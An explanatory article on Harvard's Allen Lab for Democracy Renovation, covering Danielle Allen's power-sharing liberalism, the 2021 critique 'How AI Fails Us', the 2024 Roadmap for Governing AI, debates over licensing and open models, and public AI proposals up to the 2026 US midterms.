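# The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation and its proposals for governing AI by sharing power

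## The Lab, its political theory and its early case against the AI industry, 2021 to January 2024

The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation is a research group at Harvard University that studies how democratic government can work in large, digitally connected societies. The political philosopher Danielle Allen directs the Lab, which is part of the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy. The Lab's researchers study voting, civic education and local government as well as AI. They treat democracy as a standard for judging every public policy, rather than as one policy area among many. They also think institutions and civic life decline together, because people withdraw from institutions that ignore them and those institutions then become even less responsive.

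Most rules for AI so far have started with how to limit harms. Allen and her colleagues ask first whether a technology helps people flourish, and they count a share in political and economic power as part of flourishing. An accurate, safe system could still fail that test if it let a handful of owners decide how everyone else lives.

### People and funding

Allen was directing Harvard's Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics when the Harvard Gazette profiled her in *Danielle Allen thinks our democracy needs renovation* (2023). By January 2024 she was directing the Lab, which that month released *A Roadmap for Governing AI* by Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), a public policy plan. She had already made her case against the AI industry in *How AI Fails Us* by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), which Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy published with a multi-university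 initiative on justice, health and democracy. The Lab now lists that paper with its own work.

The Lab's technology work centres on a research network called GETTING-Plurality. GETTING stands for "Governance of Emerging Technology and Tech Innovations for Next-Gen Governance", and the network's members study how to govern new technology and how to use it in governing. Allen and Sarah Hubbard, the Lab's associate director for technology and democracy, lead the network, according to the Lab's *Technology & Democracy* page. The political scientist Allison Stanger was co-director until January 2026. Members include the security expert Bruce Schneier and the philosophers Seth Lazar and Mathias Risse.

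People from the AI industry belong to the network too. The economist Glen Weyl leads a research group at Microsoft, Nick Pyati works on strategy there, and Kinney Zalesne, who co-wrote the Roadmap, used to co-lead the company's corporate strategy. Another member is a researcher at Meta, and one former member now works at OpenAI. Microsoft also gives the network money. The Roadmap thanks the company for its support, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the professional services firm EY and the Ash Center.

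So a major investor in AI helps pay for research on how society should control AI. That funding could influence the research, though the 2021 paper gives some reason not to assume deference. Three of its seven authors listed a Microsoft affiliation, yet the paper describes Microsoft's own investment in OpenAI as perhaps the most extreme example of concentrated power. Still, one paper cannot show that funding never affects which questions the network takes up.

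### Power-sharing liberalism

John Rawls, the leading liberal philosopher of the twentieth century, emphasized negative liberties. These are freedoms from interference, such as those of conscience, speech, property and bodily safety. In *Justice by Means of Democracy*, Allen (2023) gives equal standing to positive liberties, the freedoms to govern one's own life and to take part in governing the community, for instance by voting or running for office. She calls the resulting theory power-sharing liberalism.

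A review in Commonweal sets out the reasoning. Every society has rules that open some ways of life and close others. These rules shape people's lives even when nobody is interfering with them, so anyone who has no influence over the rules lacks some control over their own life. If people are equals, each of them needs that influence, and only a democracy gives it to everyone. A kindly ruler who left everyone's speech and property alone would therefore still be denying people influence they are owed.

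Allen also departs from Rawls on inequality. Rawls accepted economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. As the political theorist Jill Frank notes in an endorsement of the book, Allen replaces that rule with "difference without domination", the principle that social differences must not give some people arbitrary control over others.

It isn't objectionable in itself for a supermarket manager to earn more than the cashiers and set the rota. But if the manager can cut a cashier's hours without giving a reason, and the cashier has nobody to appeal to and no other employer in town, the cashier will probably keep quiet about unpaid overtime. If the manager is also running for the town council, the cashier may keep quiet about the campaign too. Raising the cashier's pay would satisfy a rule about income without reducing the manager's control, whereas a right of appeal would reduce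 that control even if the pay gap stayed the same.

The example also shows why economic power belongs in a theory of democracy, since people who are dependent at work can become dependent in politics too. A review in Democracy Journal quotes Allen applying her standard to "political institutions, civil society, and the economy". Her practical demands include affordable health care, low housing and energy costs, and good jobs, because people who lack these have little opportunity to take part in governing.

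A reviewer for Law & Liberty objects that Allen's principle of difference without domination would override freedom of association. Allen writes that the freedom to choose our associates "simply is freedom to discriminate", and the reviewer concludes that she would curtail association, and even speech, wherever discrimination could not otherwise end. That conclusion goes further than her theory allows, because she holds that neither negative nor positive liberties may be sacrificed. But when a private club's choice of members shuts other people out of jobs and contacts, some liberty has to give way, and a judge could not tell which from the principle alone.

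A more practical complaint about the book matters more for AI policy. *Justice by Means of the Administrative State*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, faults Allen for relying on healthy legislatures, which it considers an unlikely hope. She has since given what amounts to a reply in *Prof. Allen*, an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies. Gultasli asked her which reforms would let governments regulate AI on constitutional principles, and she put reducing the influence of money in American politics and restoring voting rights ahead of any particular rule for technology companies. She said that small minorities with financial interests have captured the institutions, and that the first need is a government in which power lies with the people. She therefore accepts that the legislatures are unhealthy and wants to repair them first. This is consistent with her theory, but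 it makes control of a fast-moving technology depend on some of the slowest reforms in American politics.

### The argument of "How AI Fails Us"

Allen wrote the 2021 paper with Divya Siddarth, then at Microsoft and the RadicalXChange Foundation; the economist Daron Acemoglu; the AI scholar Kate Crawford; the sociologist James Evans; the computer scientist Michael Jordan; and Weyl. They criticized what they called "actually existing AI", meaning AI as the leading companies fund and build it. They objected to its goal, which they identified from the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. They did not object to the underlying techniques, many of which they thought useful.

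According to Siddarth and colleagues, the companies measure progress by whether machines match or beat people, and they prize machines that work without human input. These two commitments lead to a third feature, centralization, in which a small group of engineers ends up with the money and the decisions. If the aim is a single intelligence that works alone, developers look most successful when they put the most resources into the machine and involve the fewest people. Siddarth and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Microsoft invested $1 billion in a single year through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. They compared this to the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, where investment per employee in 1975 was roughly the same. The comparison is striking but loose, because Gosplan's staff were planning an entire economy and OpenAI's were building one product.

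The paper draws on Acemoglu's research with the economist Pascual Restrepo to describe the social harms of replacing workers. New technology displaces labour when machines take over tasks, and reinstates it when new tasks appear that people do better. In the United States, these effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, and labour's share of national income held steady. After that, displacement exceeded reinstatement. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 percent of the rise in wage inequality to automation. Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge that this automation did not use what people now call AI. The figures are good evidence about the past effects of replacing labour, but applying them to AI relies on analogy.

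The 2021 paper's central philosophical claim is that human and machine intelligence come in many kinds and that technology should help them work together. Allen and Weyl later developed this idea under the name "plurality". One of the paper's several arguments is that early humans with modern anatomy improved their tools very slowly until they had institutions for sharing and remembering knowledge, which suggests that much of what looks like individual intelligence belongs to groups. Another is that different machine designs may be far better at different tasks when time is limited. Mathematical results about universal computation show that one kind of machine can in principle compute whatever any other can, but they assume unlimited time.

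The paper also warns about Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people or machines optimize for it. A social media system that maximizes clicks can spread outrage, because clicks only roughly measure what users value. An independent machine with ambitious goals has more room to go wrong in this way than a limited tool whose users can correct it.

Whether intelligence is one thing or many matters for AI policy. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) links the belief in a single scale of intelligence to fears of a machine that surpasses people at everything, and to rules based on a system's general capability. The alternative is to regulate by use, as the European Union's AI Act largely does by sorting risks according to the setting in which people deploy a system.

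In place of the industry's goals, Siddarth and colleagues propose that technology should complement people, widen participation and let many approaches build on one another. In her interview with Gultasli, Allen gave the everyday example of Zoom, which adds an ability without replacing one, since nobody can see across thousands of miles. The paper's main political example is Taiwan, where the activist and later digital minister Audrey Tang helped build online platforms for public consultation. According to the paper, more than half of Taiwan's 24 million people have taken part. The paper also gives the example of Wikipedia, citing an estimate that it accounts for nearly half the value of all Google searches on a budget several orders of magnitude smaller than Google's.

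Even DeepMind earns praise for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because computers already outperformed people at that task and the results help medical scientists. The recommendations are that companies pay people whose data and labour go into AI, give communities a say over models trained on their data, and report how their products shift economic and political power.

The authors support progressive taxes and a strong safety net, but they don't think redistribution after the fact is enough. They doubt promises of a basic income from companies that are meanwhile concentrating wealth and decision-making in their own hands. The deeper reason, in Allen's theory, is that payments from the owners of the machines would leave those owners in control.

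The evidence for the alternatives is thinner than the evidence for the harms. The authors concede that they cannot measure the collective value of pluralist projects, because nobody has tried to track it. Taiwan and Wikipedia show that such projects can succeed, but not that moving money to them from general AI would bring larger benefits.

### The 2021 argument in late 2026

Siddarth and colleagues judged the industry's vision "theoretically unpersuasive and even implausible", and its pursuit unproductive. Their judgment has proved a poor forecast of what the technology could do. By late 2026 general-purpose models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The same broad kind of system does both, which counts against the expectation that the limits of time would favour specialized designs.

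The forecast was wrong, because a few companies pursued autonomy and generality and achieved a great deal of both. A defender could answer that these models' intelligence is social, since they learned from the writing of millions of people and often work in teams. That may well explain where the ability comes from, but it does not make the forecast correct. And even if there are many kinds of intelligence, a machine could still overtake people at most of them.

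The progress also blurs the line between helping people and replacing them. In 2021 the authors named Copilot, a programming assistant built with OpenAI's technology, as an example of the more cooperative approach. Coding assistants have since become agents that can write whole programs. A tool that helps a programmer one year may do most of the job a few years later, without its makers announcing a change of purpose.

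The claim about power holds up much better. If anything, it depends on autonomous AI succeeding rather than failing, because control of a weak system is worth little. Testing the claim means looking at who owns the systems, who sets their goals and who receives the income. Competition between companies and the release of models that anyone can download both weaken the most pessimistic version. But people who download a model had no say in how its makers trained it, and several competing companies can together hold power that voters do not control. Allen told Gultasli that this concentration of power already exists, and she called for breaking it up.

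### Collapse and singularity

In January 2024 Allen and Weyl turned from the industry's goals to the effects of its products on democratic states. *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (Allen and Weyl, 2024) describes two dangers, "collapse" and "singularity", posed by generative foundation models, the large systems behind chatbots and image generators.

Collapse is the failure of the information and identity systems on which democracy relies. A fair election needs an accurate voter roll, which requires a way to establish who people are. Allen and Weyl divide the usual proofs into something you are, such as a fingerprint; something you know, such as a password; and something you have, such as a passport or a key. They expect fingerprints and physical keys to remain reliable. They see a risk to documents that a machine can copy, and to secrets, because a model can work them out from scattered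 public information, as only a gifted detective once could. Their worst case is the US Social Security number, which officials meant for one programme. It became a general proof of identity, and people have given it out so often that it is barely a secret.

AI weakens privacy for a similar reason. Much of private life stays private because few people have the skill to uncover it, and AI makes that skill widely available. This exposes dissidents and civic groups, who need to organize out of the government's sight. Allen and Weyl also fear that content tailored to each person will leave citizens without enough shared facts to act together.

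"Singularity" usually means the moment when machine intelligence outruns human control. Allen and Weyl also use it for the concentration of economic and political power beyond democratic accountability. They think the first leads to the second, because a society ruled by a single will, whether a company's, a dictator's or a machine's, no longer governs itself. They again contrast budget and workforce, putting OpenAI's budget on a par with that of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. OpenAI then had a few hundred employees, and the Manhattan Project had more than a thousand times as many.

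The obvious remedy for each danger worsens the other. A government that tries to prevent collapse by restricting AI to a few supervised developers concentrates power. Encouraging the free release of powerful models to prevent that concentration gives more people the tools of forgery and surveillance. Allen and Weyl see the same problem in two common responses. Retreat, or relying more on face-to-face contact, leaves digital life to authoritarian states. Containment, for example by watermarking machine-made content, needs worldwide cooperation to stop bad actors and tends to favour a few large firms.

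Allen and Weyl prefer "mobilization", the use of AI and modern cryptography to strengthen democratic institutions. For example, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets people show they are old enough to vote without disclosing anything else about themselves. In Taiwan's vTaiwan system, participants write short statements about a policy dispute and rate one another's. Software then groups people by how they rated the statements and picks out statements that win support across opposing groups. They hope that generative models will let such systems handle richer conversations among far more people.

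This is a fairly concrete answer to collapse, and Estonia already runs secure digital public services of the kind they have in mind. It is a weaker answer to singularity. Their examples include experiments in which Anthropic and OpenAI invited the public to help decide how AI models should behave. Such a consultation shares power only if its result is binding, but the company still chooses the question and can disregard the answer.

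### After the 2024 elections

Many observers expected AI-made disinformation to upend elections in 2024, which made the year an early, partial test of the fear of collapse. Dean Jackson, a researcher on democracy and technology, and Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, reviewed that year in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025). They found many attempts, including fabricated newspapers, chatbots that impersonated politicians, and fake intimate images of women running for office, but not the predicted catastrophe. They explain that adding more disinformation achieves little on an internet already full of misleading material, and that persuading people of what they already believe takes no technical sophistication. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, also thinks AI is unlikely to change election results much in the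 near future, and worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions.

This counts against a sudden collapse through fake content. It has much less bearing on the identity systems that worried Allen and Weyl, because a voter register or a benefits office can fail without any viral video. Official channels were also under attack before modern generative AI, which makes such attacks cheaper and harder to spot. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million public comments on internet regulation. Jackson and Woolley report that about a third came from automated accounts that telecommunications companies had created, and another third from a single student.

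The two essays largely agree about concentrated power, but Jackson and Woolley also explain how AI could weaken democracy. They argue that wealthy elites have tolerated democracy and its demands for redistribution partly because they needed educated workers. If the owners of AI come to believe they no longer need those workers, ordinary people will lose bargaining power, and elections may survive as a façade. Jackson and Woolley also expect chatbots to draw readers and income away from news organizations, while a few companies gain more control over what the public learns. These forecasts concern the coming decades, so the quiet outcome of 2024 is not evidence against them. Their doubts about the technology itself, for which they cite research in which reasoning models gave up quickly on complex problems, have held up less well.

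The real disagreement is over mobilization. Jackson and Woolley distrust attempts to run democratic processes through AI, because argument between people has effects that no summary of their opinions can reproduce. They cite field experiments in which about 500 American voters met to discuss divisive policies and came away with closer views and less hostility towards the other party. They want governments to adopt AI slowly, after small trials such as one among state employees in Pennsylvania, and with human-rights audits. By their standard, a system like vTaiwan is acceptable as long as citizens read one another's statements and officials have to respond, but not if officials use a model to predict what the citizens would have said.

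## The 2024 Roadmap for Governing AI

The Roadmap turns the Lab's ideas into a plan for government. Allen and colleagues released it as an Ash Center working paper in January 2024, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published a revised version in January 2025. The revision added a seventh author, Omoaholo Omoakhalen, whom the Ash Center's *Technology & Democracy* page lists as the founder of Remake Africa.

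The working paper lists 16 recommendations, but Allen and colleagues count 17 in the journal abstract. The abstract gives only the total, so the extra one could be a new proposal or an old one split in two. The change in emphasis is clearer. The working paper's abstract mentions power-sharing liberalism only in outlining the paper's steps. The journal abstract presents it as humanity's "best chance" of enjoying AI's benefits while avoiding its dangers, and as a better fit for AI than the frameworks governments already use. Both versions organize the work of government into six tasks.

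### From flourishing to a share in power

Allen and colleagues observe that designers planning a product ask whether it is useful, whether it beats the competition and how it will make money, but rarely whether it helps people flourish. Governments don't focus on flourishing either. The European Union, Britain and Japan concentrate on protecting rights, the United States adds national security and economic competitiveness, and China controls content in the name of socialist values. Rules on privacy and transparency protect individuals but give little guidance on which technologies a society should want or pay for.

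The Roadmap's alternative rests on four propositions. Technology should advance human flourishing. People cannot flourish without autonomy, the ability to chart their own course in life. Autonomy requires democratic governance, because people live under shared rules and need a say in making them. It also requires economic empowerment, which in the Roadmap means a productive role in the economy and some power relative to the owners of capital, not just an income.

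The link from flourishing to autonomy is the most open to dispute, because the Roadmap defines autonomy to include positive liberties, such as a share in governing public life. Given that definition, the need for democracy follows almost automatically. But a farmer in a monarchy who has good health, a close family and work she values seems to be flourishing, though she has never voted. Allen's argument about influence over the rules shows that the farmer is missing something, but not that she can't flourish without it. A more modest claim, that people without political power have little protection if their rulers' interests change, would support most of the same policies.

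*What does safe responsible AI really mean*, a commentary from the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, welcomes the paper's breadth but finds that its principles can be as "vague and elusive" as the ones it criticizes. The complaint is fair. The four propositions are more useful for choosing a regulator's questions than for answering them, because they provide no way to weigh one effect on flourishing against another. For example, a companion chatbot might ease someone's loneliness tonight but also give them less reason to call a friend.

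### Biased software and weakened courts

The Roadmap's most useful distinction is between capabilities risks, which come from what an AI system itself does, and interaction risks, which arise when the system interacts with a human institution. Allen and colleagues illustrate both with software that some courts use to help decide whether to release a defendant on bail before trial. If developers train the software on records that reflect racial bias, its recommendations will reinforce the bias, which is a capabilities risk. If judges come to rely on the software and hand over more and more of the decision, people may stop seeing the court as legitimate, which is an interaction risk.

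Better training data could reduce the bias, but it would not stop judges from deferring to the software. It might even encourage them, since a busy judge can more easily justify relying on a more accurate program. Testing the software in isolation would not reveal this problem, so someone would have to study the courts that use it.

Allen and colleagues also ask who bears the effects. Coal mining, for example, injured miners, made some companies and ruined others, raised living standards for billions of people and warmed the climate. Frameworks such as the EU's AI Act draw heavily on the rules for medical and behavioural research, which have focused mainly on harm to individuals. Such rules can easily miss a slow loss of trust in the courts, because there may be no single defendant who can show that it injured them.

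### Gaps in the European and American rules

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts. Allen and colleagues call the list impressive but find three gaps. It often misses harms that occur while companies build AI, including poor labour conditions and damage to the climate. It fails to ban some highly dangerous uses, such as facial recognition systems linked to human rights abuses. It also includes no strategy for spotting new kinds of harm as systems become more powerful.

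The Roadmap's criticisms are based largely on the 2021 draft of the AI Act, because the EU had not yet published the final text. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which answers part of the third criticism.

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, comes closer to what the roadmap proposes. The order set up councils to coordinate federal agencies, told the Department of Energy to develop ways of testing models, and required companies with large amounts of computing power to report to the Department of Commerce. The roadmap mainly criticizes the order for addressing individual well-being and the economy but overlooking threats to democratic stability, including fraud that affects elections, officials who trust AI tools too much, and the growing power of technology executives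 over the public. It also criticizes the order's section on hiring for leaving out people trained in ethics.

*Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2026) is more favourable to the Biden administration, using its initiatives as examples of an approach built on public values, the expertise of specialist agencies and public participation in policymaking. The two assessments are compatible, because an administration can consult widely about its AI rules without asking how AI will affect elections or the balance of power between companies and voters. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

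### Six tasks for government

The first of the six tasks is to reduce harm. Allen and colleagues think existing laws on discrimination, consumer protection and labour can deal with many near-term harms, provided the agencies that enforce them hire people who understand AI. A new regulator would coordinate those agencies so that, for example, a bank supervisor and a hospital inspector don't develop incompatible tests for the same model. Makers of low-risk apps could classify their own products and seek a certificate from an industry-supported board. The regulator would audit the board's catalogue. This would save the regulator time, but a company with a risky product has a reason to call it safe, so the arrangement depends on frequent audits.

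The regulator would also watch for abilities that nobody had planned or expected. It would license laboratories whose research is likely to give models new capabilities, set standards for testing and security, and decide what a model must pass before release. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security would be able to run their own evaluations. The roadmap proposes that the Department of Energy invest in computing power independent of the private sector for this purpose, because the government might otherwise have to rent computers from the companies it was inspecting.

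The paper is less clear about who this regulator would be. In one passage the authors call for a free-standing body, but their recommendation for the United States names the Department of Commerce. The choice matters because the department also promotes American business and might hesitate to refuse a licence to a successful company. Licensing, probably the paper's most contentious idea, appears only in the discussion. The formal recommendation refers more mildly to "oversight" of frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models.

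The third task is blocking bad actors. Criminals and hostile states can use AI to forge video, find weaknesses in software or plan money laundering. Allen and colleagues recommend AI systems that outsiders can audit, stronger security testing, and cooperation between countries on security incidents. They also want to redesign digital services to make synthetic content harder to produce and easier to identify. This redesign faces the same difficulty that Allen raised about watermarking in her essay with Weyl, which is that the people most intent on forgery have the least reason to cooperate.

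For the fourth task, Allen and colleagues want governments to look for benefits as carefully as dangers, and to fund research where commercial development is not the best route. Their examples include personalized teaching, drug development, easier participation in politics, and tools that protect people from fraud by supplying context. They make a case for spending more but give no budget or order of priority to guide that spending.

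All of this requires skilled staff, so the fifth task is to persuade universities with many science and engineering graduates to build an expectation that those graduates will spend part of their careers in national service. Every public-sector AI team should also include someone trained in ethics. Gilbert + Tobin in effect call the national service idea "a little wistful", and an expectation probably can't compete with the salaries that AI companies pay. The roadmap also suggests scholarships and public research funding, which give graduates a stronger reason to join.

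The last task is to strengthen what Allen and colleagues call democratic steering capacity, the public's ability to direct technology through public institutions. The other five tasks depend on it. Moving decisions from companies to federal agencies shares power only if the agencies answer to voters, which they may not do if lobbyists capture them.

The Roadmap recommends non-partisan primaries and either ranked-choice or approval voting. In ranked-choice voting, people list candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those ballots to each voter's next choice. Candidates therefore want to be the second choice of their rivals' supporters, which gives them a reason not to insult those rivals. In approval voting, people mark every candidate they find acceptable, which creates a similar incentive. These changes are intended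 to reduce the demand for toxic campaign material, which AI makes cheap to produce.

The mechanism is plausible for candidates but weaker for a foreign government or an anonymous donor, since neither needs anyone's second preference. In its discussion, the roadmap cautiously says that political scientists should keep studying such reforms, but it formally recommends adopting them. It also recommends funding digital civic infrastructure, the technology through which governments inform, hear and serve people, and cites Taiwan's consultation systems and Estonia's public services.

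### Rules between countries and inside companies

Allen and colleagues want a global accord with two commitments. Governments would promise not to be the first to use generative foundation models against civilians or digital infrastructure, and they would prohibit the unregulated release of open-source models, which anyone can obtain and modify. States that pledged not to attack other countries' civilians and critical infrastructure first would keep control over how they used AI at home. The accord's institution could be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, or on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets policy on money laundering.

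The Task Force looks like the more practical example to follow. Inspectors can measure uranium, but AI models are harder to track because a government can copy one onto ordinary storage, and the victim of a cyberattack may never prove who launched it. The Task Force mainly examines whether countries have adequate laws and enforce them. An AI body could do the same for testing and security rules without finding every hidden copy of a model.

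Such an accord could not rest on the Roadmap's philosophy, because the Roadmap acknowledges that its commitment to democracy is a problem for non-democratic states. It expects global rules to build on interests that China shares with the democracies, such as political stability and preventing ethnic hatred. Stability is an awkward foundation for a theory of shared power, since governments often cite it when they silence critics.

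Allen and colleagues also call for experiments in how AI companies govern themselves. They were writing soon after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the board left. They took this as a warning about laboratories that try to serve both a public mission and private investors. Their suggestions include putting members of the public on company boards and regularly using citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate and advise. They do not specify whether a company could overrule an assembly.

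### Present harms and existential risk

Many people who work on AI policy stress either harms that have already arrived, such as biased policing software, or catastrophes that more powerful systems might cause, up to human extinction. Allen and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. They argue that the dispute between the two groups is an organizational problem rather than a philosophical one if existing agencies handle present harms and a new body watches for emerging dangers.

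This argument has merit. One office can investigate discriminatory hiring while another tests whether a model can help design a weapon. The two jobs need different skills, and some measures, such as hiring technical staff, help with both.

But however the offices are organized, a legislature still has to decide how much money each one gets. Suppose it can afford either 200 more discrimination investigators or a computing centre for testing dangerous models. The choice depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and on the philosophical question of how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against a smaller loss that is certain.

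The 2024 roadmap calls extreme scenarios "far-out and low likelihood" and suggests that people who worry about them have taken cues from science fiction. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead makes the most advanced systems the main focus of short-term policy, on the grounds that society is least prepared for them and that a government can supervise a few companies without a huge expansion of its staff. Someone who accepts this priority will divide the budget differently from Allen, even if they agree on which agency should do what.

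Budgets can grow, but the conflict is harder to resolve when the remedy for one danger makes another worse, as Allen and Weyl had recognized with open models. A company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and users may be able to remove its safeguards. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes an approach that includes limiting access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Supporters argue that acting when companies train and release models can reduce the risks from later uses. Yet limiting access to weights would also widen the gap in power that the Roadmap lists among the threats to democracy.

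An agency responsible for weapons risks would therefore want to restrict some releases that an agency responsible for competition would want to encourage, even if both did their jobs perfectly. The coordinating regulator could settle this conflict only by judging which danger was worse. "No unregulated release" leaves that judgement open, because the phrase could mean either a light test that nearly every model passes or rules so strict that they amount to a ban.

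Concern about safety can lead to proposals for much more concentrated AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a plan for a US-led project with allied countries that might eventually carry out most of the largest training runs, and acknowledges that this could reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. By Allen's standard, a single project would be objectionable, even if it were perfectly safe, unless the people subject to its decisions had a real say in them. Allen and colleagues are right that governments can work on present and future dangers at once, but the disagreement about which to prioritize would continue inside the government.

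### Whom licensing would favour

Licensing raises the same conflict between safety and the spread of power. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) makes the case for licensing, but only for activities that might cause large-scale harm and that other kinds of regulation seem unable to control. A licence to release a model may come too late, because thieves can steal the model before then, and companies often use models internally or test them on a small scale first. A licence to develop the model would apply earlier, and would let the regulator see what was coming and adapt its rules.

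*Certified Safe* (2024) records that Altman and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, endorsed licensing in testimony to the US Senate. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed it in their framework for an AI law.

Altman's support for licensing has added to the suspicion that it would benefit the companies already in the lead. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that a licence forces a company to prove itself before it earns anything, which many newcomers, unlike established firms, cannot afford. This would create an "insurmountable" barrier to entry, reduce competition and make incumbents more secure. If this is right, the Roadmap's method of controlling powerful companies would protect them from rivals.

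The objection is strongest against the scheme it addresses, which would require every provider of a generative AI service to demonstrate fairness and accuracy before entering the market. The Roadmap would license only laboratories whose work is likely to produce new capabilities, so a start-up that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model would not need a licence. A company training a rival to the leading models would need one, but it would already be spending so much on computing that the cost of testing would probably not decide whether it entered the market.

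Delay and discretion are a greater worry than cost. If a regulator can postpone a decision indefinitely, or apply standards that only the leading companies helped to write, newcomers may find it hard to raise money. The regulator may also come to prefer supervising only a few companies. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce these dangers without abandoning licensing. Incumbents' support is poor evidence for or against licensing. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. A company could sincerely believe that and still benefit from rules that keep competitors out.

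A narrow licence is therefore defensible, but it does not spread power by itself. Allen and colleagues support using anti-monopoly law alongside it. Their proposal for public computing power would help competitors less than it might seem, because its stated purpose is to let the government evaluate models, so a newcomer would still need to find computers to train one.

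## Public AI, competition and platform law, 2025 to 2026

President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Companies training very large models no longer had to tell the Department of Commerce about their safety tests, and agencies no longer had instructions to develop their own. Trump could end these duties without a vote in Congress because Biden had created them by executive order.

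The Lab's other proposals depend less on a single federal regulator. They would create publicly owned AI systems, break up concentrated ownership and make platforms answerable in court for what their algorithms promote. Most still need federal money or legislation, and the federal politics of AI changed sharply in late 2026.

### Federal policy since the revocation

In later orders, Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and moved to curb state laws, according to GZERO Media. But Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters favoured a role for state and federal regulators. Congress had also rejected a moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously before Trump acted against them by order.

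The White House then moved some way towards oversight. On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration has since set a deadline for companies to hire outside auditors.

An outside audit goes further than the revoked order, which required companies to report but not to let anyone check their reports. It falls well short of the Roadmap, in which the government would license the riskiest laboratories and test models on its own computers. Under the accord, companies choose and pay their auditors, who therefore have a reason to please them. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but American law requires public companies to be audited, and a federal oversight board inspects the audit firms. The accord has no comparable legal force, and a company that dislikes its auditor's findings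 could leave.

Legislation became more likely in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, estimated that they could hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They would still lack the 60 senators needed to end debate on most bills and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so a strong AI law would need votes from some Republican senators and probably Trump's signature. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports Hashim's prediction that a bill on frontier models will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. It also cites the journalist Casey Newton, who warns that years of argument about social media after 2016 led to no meaningful regulation from Congress.

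The mandate is less clear than the size of the victory suggests. In *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*, Hendrix (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, but Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The poll and Hashim can both be right, because someone who was already going to vote Democratic can sincerely name data centres as a major reason.

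The Ash Center commentary *What the 2026 Midterm Results Mean for Technology Policy* draws the themes of the elections from local ballot measures and the proposals of newly elected officials. The ballot measures gave voters the more immediate power. Newsroom America counts at least 38 jurisdictions where voters approved bans or restrictions on data centres, and Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion of American capacity. These votes are a real but crude form of democratic steering capacity, because a town can refuse a data centre but has no say in how a company trains or uses the models that would have run there, and the company may build elsewhere.

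Some of the officials' proposals would apply to the AI models themselves. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) notes that Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, called for a federal agency to regulate frontier models, much as the Roadmap had. He also campaigned for a public "AI dividend". By Allen's standard the agency matters more, because a dividend would leave the owners in control.

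### Publicly provided AI

Regulation limits what companies do with their AI systems. The Lab also wants AI systems that those companies do not own. *Policy 101: Public AI*, a short primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, describes public AI as AI that governments and non-profit organizations develop and run for public benefit. Public AI could include computing power, data and models, which the primer treats as layers of a "stack" because each depends on the one below. For example, a state could own a computing centre and lend it to universities without training a model.

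Their definition also covers regulating private AI companies like public utilities. An electricity company usually has to serve everyone in its area on terms that a regulator approves. Under similar rules, an AI company might have to sell access to a rival on the same terms as to its own subsidiary. This regulation needs much less public money than building models, but it does need legislation and a capable regulator.

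Public provision would counter concentration mainly by giving people an alternative. Suppose a state benefits office runs on one company's model, and the company doubles its price or changes how the model treats claimants. If the office has no substitute and no staff who understand the system, it has to accept. A public model would let it leave, and that possibility alone might lead the company to offer better terms. The same reasoning applies to Allen's cashier, who has less to fear from the manager if another employer in town is hiring.

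Schneier and colleagues also want governments to recruit technical staff and train existing civil servants, so that agencies outsource less. They ask for political oversight and public participation in running the public systems. They expect public computing to help researchers and public-interest projects that companies serve poorly. This would fill a gap in the Roadmap, whose public computers were for evaluating other people's models.

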